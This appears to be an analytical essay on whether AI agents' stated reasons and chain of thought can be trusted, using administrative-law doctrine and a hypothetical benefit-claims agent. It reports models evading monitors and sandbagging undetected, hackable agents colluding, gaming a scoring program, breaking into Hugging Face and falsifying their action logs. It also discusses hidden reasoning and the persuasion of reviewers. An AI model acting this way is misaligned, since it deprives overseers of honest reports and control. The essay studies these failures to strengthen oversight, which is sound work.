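Developers can test their newest models in ways that outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to tell from Astra's reasoning what the model is doing. The Stack noted that the system card, OpenAI's longer report on the model, calls this "a substantial decrease".

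According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. In 2025, by contrast, METR's results held up when its researchers made modest attempts to get models to hide their reasoning.

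OpenAI says that most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than Sol did. OpenAI also found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text, and infers that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This matches the pattern in METR's data.

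But good conduct is harder to confirm when a model's reasoning reveals less. One measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts how often a model reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it. A few days after the launch, OpenAI clarified that this covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. A model that stopped writing such thoughts down would score better whether or not they still affected what it did. OpenAI says in the card that readers should consider the limits of monitoring when interpreting the absence of observed failures.

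The design of future models could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so they can do more computation for each word they write. The experts it interviewed feared that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. METR's result depends on models having to write down their reasoning on hard tasks, and such designs would reduce the number of tasks where they have to.

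### Testing a reason by changing the facts

A counterfactual test can check a model's stated reasons without relying on the model to disclose what influenced it. The tester changes a factor and sees whether the decision changes as the stated reasons imply. The hint experiment is one example, and an organisation can do the same with real files.

Suppose a lender's model refuses 400 applicants and gives missed payments as the reason. The lender runs their files again with the missed payments removed, and the model approves 300 of them, so the stated reason made the difference for those 300. Removing the missed payments didn't change the decision for the other 100, but they may also have had low incomes, which would have been enough to refuse them.

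The lender then runs all 1,000 files again with a different surname and changes nothing else. The model now approves 30, though none of its explanations had mentioned names. Models can give different answers to the same file, so the lender also runs the original files a second time, and 10 refusals turn into approvals by chance. The surname therefore probably decided about 20 cases.

The check on missed payments would not have revealed the problem with surnames, because it tests only the reasons the model gave. Somebody had to suspect the problem to find it. Lenders will think of surnames, but probably not of every odd detail that might sway a model. It is also difficult to change one fact in a realistic file without making the rest implausible. Still, a model can be tested on the same 1,000 files three times, whereas an official would be expected to notice the repetition.

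### Training models to describe their own decisions

Developers might be able to train models to give more accurate accounts of their reasons, but ordinary training for right answers doesn't seem to achieve this. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, such training improved faithfulness a little before the gains levelled off. When models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring during training, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which rewarding only correct answers made reasoning 10 to 14 percentage points less faithful without changing accuracy. Penalising a model for bad stated reasons can improve those reasons without improving its conduct.

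Developers could instead reward a model when what it says about its decisions matches what it does. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers usually train each answer separately, so they can't catch a model whose account of itself conflicts with its other answers. They propose scoring several answers together. If a model says it would refuse one request but not another, the developer can give it both requests and reward it if the prediction is correct.

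A model could pass a loose version of this test by being vague. An account such as "I weigh all the relevant factors" is consistent with almost any set of decisions. Hase and Potts (2026), whose work Basu and Chakraborty summarise, seem to handle this better by rewarding reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first would do if the facts were different. A vague account doesn't help the second model do this, whereas "I refused because of two missed payments" implies that a clean record would have led to approval.

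Pres and colleagues distinguish training a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour from training its behaviour to fit its descriptions. A lender that wants to discover a bias in its model needs an accurate description of how the model makes decisions. If the lender has already approved the model's stated criteria, it would rather the model followed them. Either kind of training could go wrong. A model might learn to describe its decisions accurately only in the kinds of cases its developer thought to check. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

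## Requiring reasons from AI agents that act for others

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by paying invoices, deciding claims or changing computer settings. An organisation that gives an agent such authority is delegating discretion, and it could require the agent to give reasons for its decisions, as Congress requires of federal agencies.

Suppose a government department lets an AI agent decide claims for a mobility benefit, which goes to people who cannot reliably walk 50 metres. A doctor writes that one claimant can manage 50 metres "on a good day". Her file also contains a note from a call-centre worker who thought she was exaggerating. The agent refuses her claim and writes that the medical evidence shows she can walk the distance.

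### Filing the reasons first

The *Chenery* rule is the part of the legal duty to give reasons that is easiest to apply to AI agents. The department can program its payment system to reject any refusal submitted without reasons, and tell appeal reviewers to ignore reasons that the agent gives later.

Reasons given after the fact deserve even less trust when they come from an AI agent than when they come from an official. If someone asks the agent a month later why it refused a claim, it usually has only the file and the saved text to go on. It will construct a plausible account from those, as Kirstjen Nielsen had to when explaining a decision that Elaine Duke had made. Even if the agent files its reasons before refusing the claim, it may have settled on refusal before it began to write them.

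*State Farm* suggests that the statement should also cover the obvious alternatives. One alternative here was to ask the doctor how many good days the claimant has. The department could list the alternatives that every refusal must discuss, but a model can easily write a sentence on each one, so discussing them all would be very weak evidence that the agent had considered them.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, suggest a stronger safeguard for agencies that set standards, which is to have the AI set out three options with their advantages and disadvantages and let staff choose one. They think this puts an agency on firmer legal ground than adopting the only option the AI proposes. This could work for a pollution limit, but an official with a minute for each benefit claim might just pick whichever option the AI made sound best.

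### Ping's three demands

Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, considers whether a model's chain of thought could satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act. According to Ping, a government AI tool would have to do three things reasonably well:

- use the available evidence accurately, with no more bias than a human decision-maker;
- explain its decisions in enough detail for another model or a person to replicate them, at least in theory;
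- give explanations with "fidelity to the actual reasoning process the model followed".

Ping concludes that the method is promising but not ready. Much of the evidence for this conclusion concerns models prompted to think step by step. Developers now train models to reason at length, so current models need a new assessment.

They can probably meet the first demand in many cases, and a department can check whether they have. In the example, anyone who compares the refusal with the doctor's letter will see that the agent dropped the words "on a good day".

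The department can test replication by running the same file repeatedly. Suppose the agent refuses this claim in 31 of 40 runs. The claimant then had nearly a one in four chance of getting the benefit on identical evidence, which is arbitrary in the everyday sense, however good the explanation looks. But a model that always treated call-centre notes as correct would refuse her in all 40 runs and pass the test, even if the notes were wrong.

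Current models can't reliably meet the demand for fidelity in a case like this, because the reasons they give often leave out influences as simple as a one-line note. The demand is more realistic for complicated work that a model has to reason through in writing, such as tracing a fraud through hundreds of transactions, but most of a benefit agent's job is routine refusals.

Ping derives the demand for sincere reasons from the first *Chenery* decision, but the rule in that case concerns when reasons are given, not whether they are sincere. Jones and Ünel expect courts to judge a rule made with AI mostly on its face, even though staff may be unable to confirm that a model's justification reflects how the model decided. An agent could therefore satisfy a court and still fail Ping's test.

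There are still good grounds for asking more of an AI agent than of an official. The courts' practical objections to questioning officials don't apply to testing a model. A hidden influence on an official affects only her own cases, whereas one on a model could affect every claim in the country if the same model decides them all.

### What recorded reasoning showed in July 2026

The largest test so far of using agents' recorded reasoning as evidence followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

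OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to appear to have succeeded. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program in their reasoning, 89 showed an interest in finding solutions or other agents' work, and 21 wanted to help their fellow agents or the group.

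OpenAI's own technical report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. When the researchers had each agent sorted by its main motive, about 60% fell under understanding the scoring and about 30% under finding solutions or other agents' work. A developer who accepted OpenAI's explanation might lock away only the answers and leave the scoring program exposed.

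The researchers acknowledged that these figures are uncertain, because an AI model did the sorting and they had no time to check it carefully. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and it made errors that the researchers missed for some time. They didn't catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account, although the researchers say they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

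Some of OpenAI's evidence supports the agents' stated motives without relying on what the agents said. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. This is what one would expect if agents turned to cheating because their tasks seemed impossible, as many of them had written.

The agents were also very frank. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Nobody had asked them to justify themselves, and they seem to have thought little about who might read their reasoning. A benefit agent writes its formal statement for a reader, so the department may learn more from the agent's working notes.

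### A record the agent cannot edit

The same agents focused heavily on the record of their actions. They wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check it for cheating, so they developed ways to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the false entries in the researchers' transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use different logs.

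American courts normally rely on a record that the agency itself compiles, and in the census case the first version left out the most revealing documents. A department that uses an AI agent can get a more reliable record by having other systems keep it. The document store can show whether the agent opened the doctor's letter it claims to have read, the payment system can separately log the refusal, and the department can keep the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model. The agent would have to tamper with all of these to falsify the record convincingly.

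Even an accurate record of an agent's reasoning is useful only if somebody reads it. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, although the agents had been writing about their plans throughout. The company has since expanded its automated monitoring of reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. But OpenAI built that system knowing what had happened, and it may work less well on a different kind of incident.

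### A reviewer who may be too easily persuaded

Suppose the claimant appeals and a human reviewer reads the agent's explanation. She can't judge from its length and polish how much care went into it, since writing takes the agent no effort. The explanation might also convince her when it shouldn't.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. Some of the persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. These debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and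 the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

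A benefits reviewer is in a better position than the people in the experiments were, because she has the file, knows the rules and can take time to check. The models in the experiments were also told to persuade, whereas the department's agent only has to explain. But if developers reward an agent whenever reviewers accept its explanations, it may learn to persuade them without being told to. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can also write many candidate responses and select the most persuasive, so the department should store the agent's drafts.

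In the experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This decline wouldn't help the claimant, because the reviewer decides her appeal soon after reading the explanation.

The department could limit the agent to 150 words and make it cite a page for every factual claim. The experiment with shorter, slower replies gives this some support, although it changed length and speed together, and the restricted model still matched the coached debaters. It would be safer for the reviewer to read the doctor's letter and form a provisional view before she sees the explanation. Under *Vavilov*, by contrast, Canadian judges must start with the official's reasons. That order respects the official's judgment, but it also lets a persuasive writer influence judges before they have formed their own view.

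### Running the claim again on different facts

The reviewer can also run a counterfactual test by deleting the call-centre note and running the agent again, which she couldn't do with an official who had already read the note. If the agent refuses the claim in 31 of 40 runs with the note but only 9 of 40 without it, the note made a large difference, even though the stated reason was purely medical.

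OpenAI ran a similar comparison after the break-in. In preliminary tests, it replaced the agents' sparser research setup with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by more than 99%. Investigators might not have learned from the agents' reasons alone how much the setup mattered.

But a reviewer can only rerun a model she has access to. The three outside researchers could not query the model that had driven most of the attack, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Their remit also didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this, along with whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.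 METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

A department that buys its agent from a supplier should make the supplier keep each version available for as long as claimants can appeal. Otherwise the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone wants to test it.

### When the reasons fail

Sending a rejected explanation back to the agent for a better one would be close to pointless. The SEC took more than a year to write new reasons for its order against Chenery, but the agent could write new ones in seconds and keep trying. If a reviewer mistakenly accepts 5% of bad explanations and each attempt is independent, an agent allowed 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting a bad refusal through.

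A failed explanation should therefore cancel the refusal. Someone else should then decide the claim again, without the call-centre note and after the doctor has answered the question about good days. The reviewer can still question the agent, as long as she treats its replies as evidence and not as new reasons for the refusal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies makes its behaviour easier to predict.

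The department can also correct cases in which nobody appealed. When a court finds that an official relied on something improper, her earlier decisions usually stand unless the people affected challenge them. If the note influenced the decision on this claim, the department can find every refusal with a similar note, rerun those files without the note, and have staff review those whose outcome changes. Where few people appeal, this could help far more claimants than the appeal.

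### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

All these checks work better if the agent's working notes are honest, and how developers train the agent may affect whether they are. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer could let the grader read the working notes, or chain of thought, and deduct points for bad reasoning.

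OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* says that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning so that monitors can still learn from it. Suppose a grader deducted points whenever the benefit agent wrote, "The call-centre note suggests she is exaggerating, so I should refuse." The agent could avoid the penalty by ignoring the note, or by relying on it without mentioning it. If it learned to do the latter, its decisions would still be biased, but its written reasoning would no longer show the bias.

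The company admitted that graders had accidentally seen the models' reasoning during some of the training for models it had released. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. The finding is reassuring about limited exposure, but it does not show that deliberately penalizing models for their reasoning over a sustained period would be harmless.

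Models have not been good at tailoring their reasoning, which is another reason to trust it when nobody has graded it. OpenAI made this argument in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but it is weaker now because the company reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes. The department could compensate by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. In OpenAI's tests, such a model could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. The extra expense may be worthwhile for refusals, even if it isn't for payments.

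Grading an agent only on its results can reward bad reasoning. If call-centre workers are usually right when they report exaggeration, an agent that simply believes them will score well, and training will strengthen the habit. A grader that read the reasoning could mark the agent down for this.

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not remove all the pressure on it, either. Since the break-in, OpenAI has had monitors read reasoning during training and alert staff, who can stop the run. If a developer abandons models whose reasoning looks bad and keeps the others, it may end up selecting models that write less down, even if no grader deducts points.

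Customers also have to take a developer's word for what its graders saw. After Astra's launch, reports claimed that OpenAI might have deliberately limited how much outsiders could see to make the model more capable. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, had jointly described readable reasoning as a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

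A duty to give reasons needs somebody to reject bad ones, and OpenAI wants to keep that pressure off the chain of thought. The department could therefore treat the agent's two texts differently. Reviewers would judge the formal statement and overturn refusals that it failed to support. Nobody would score the working notes, but auditors would read a random sample to look for influences that the statements had left out. They could reverse decisions or stop using the model based on what they found. But if the supplier trained the next version to avoid whatever the auditors had complained about in the notes, that version might learn to stop mentioning the call-centre worker.
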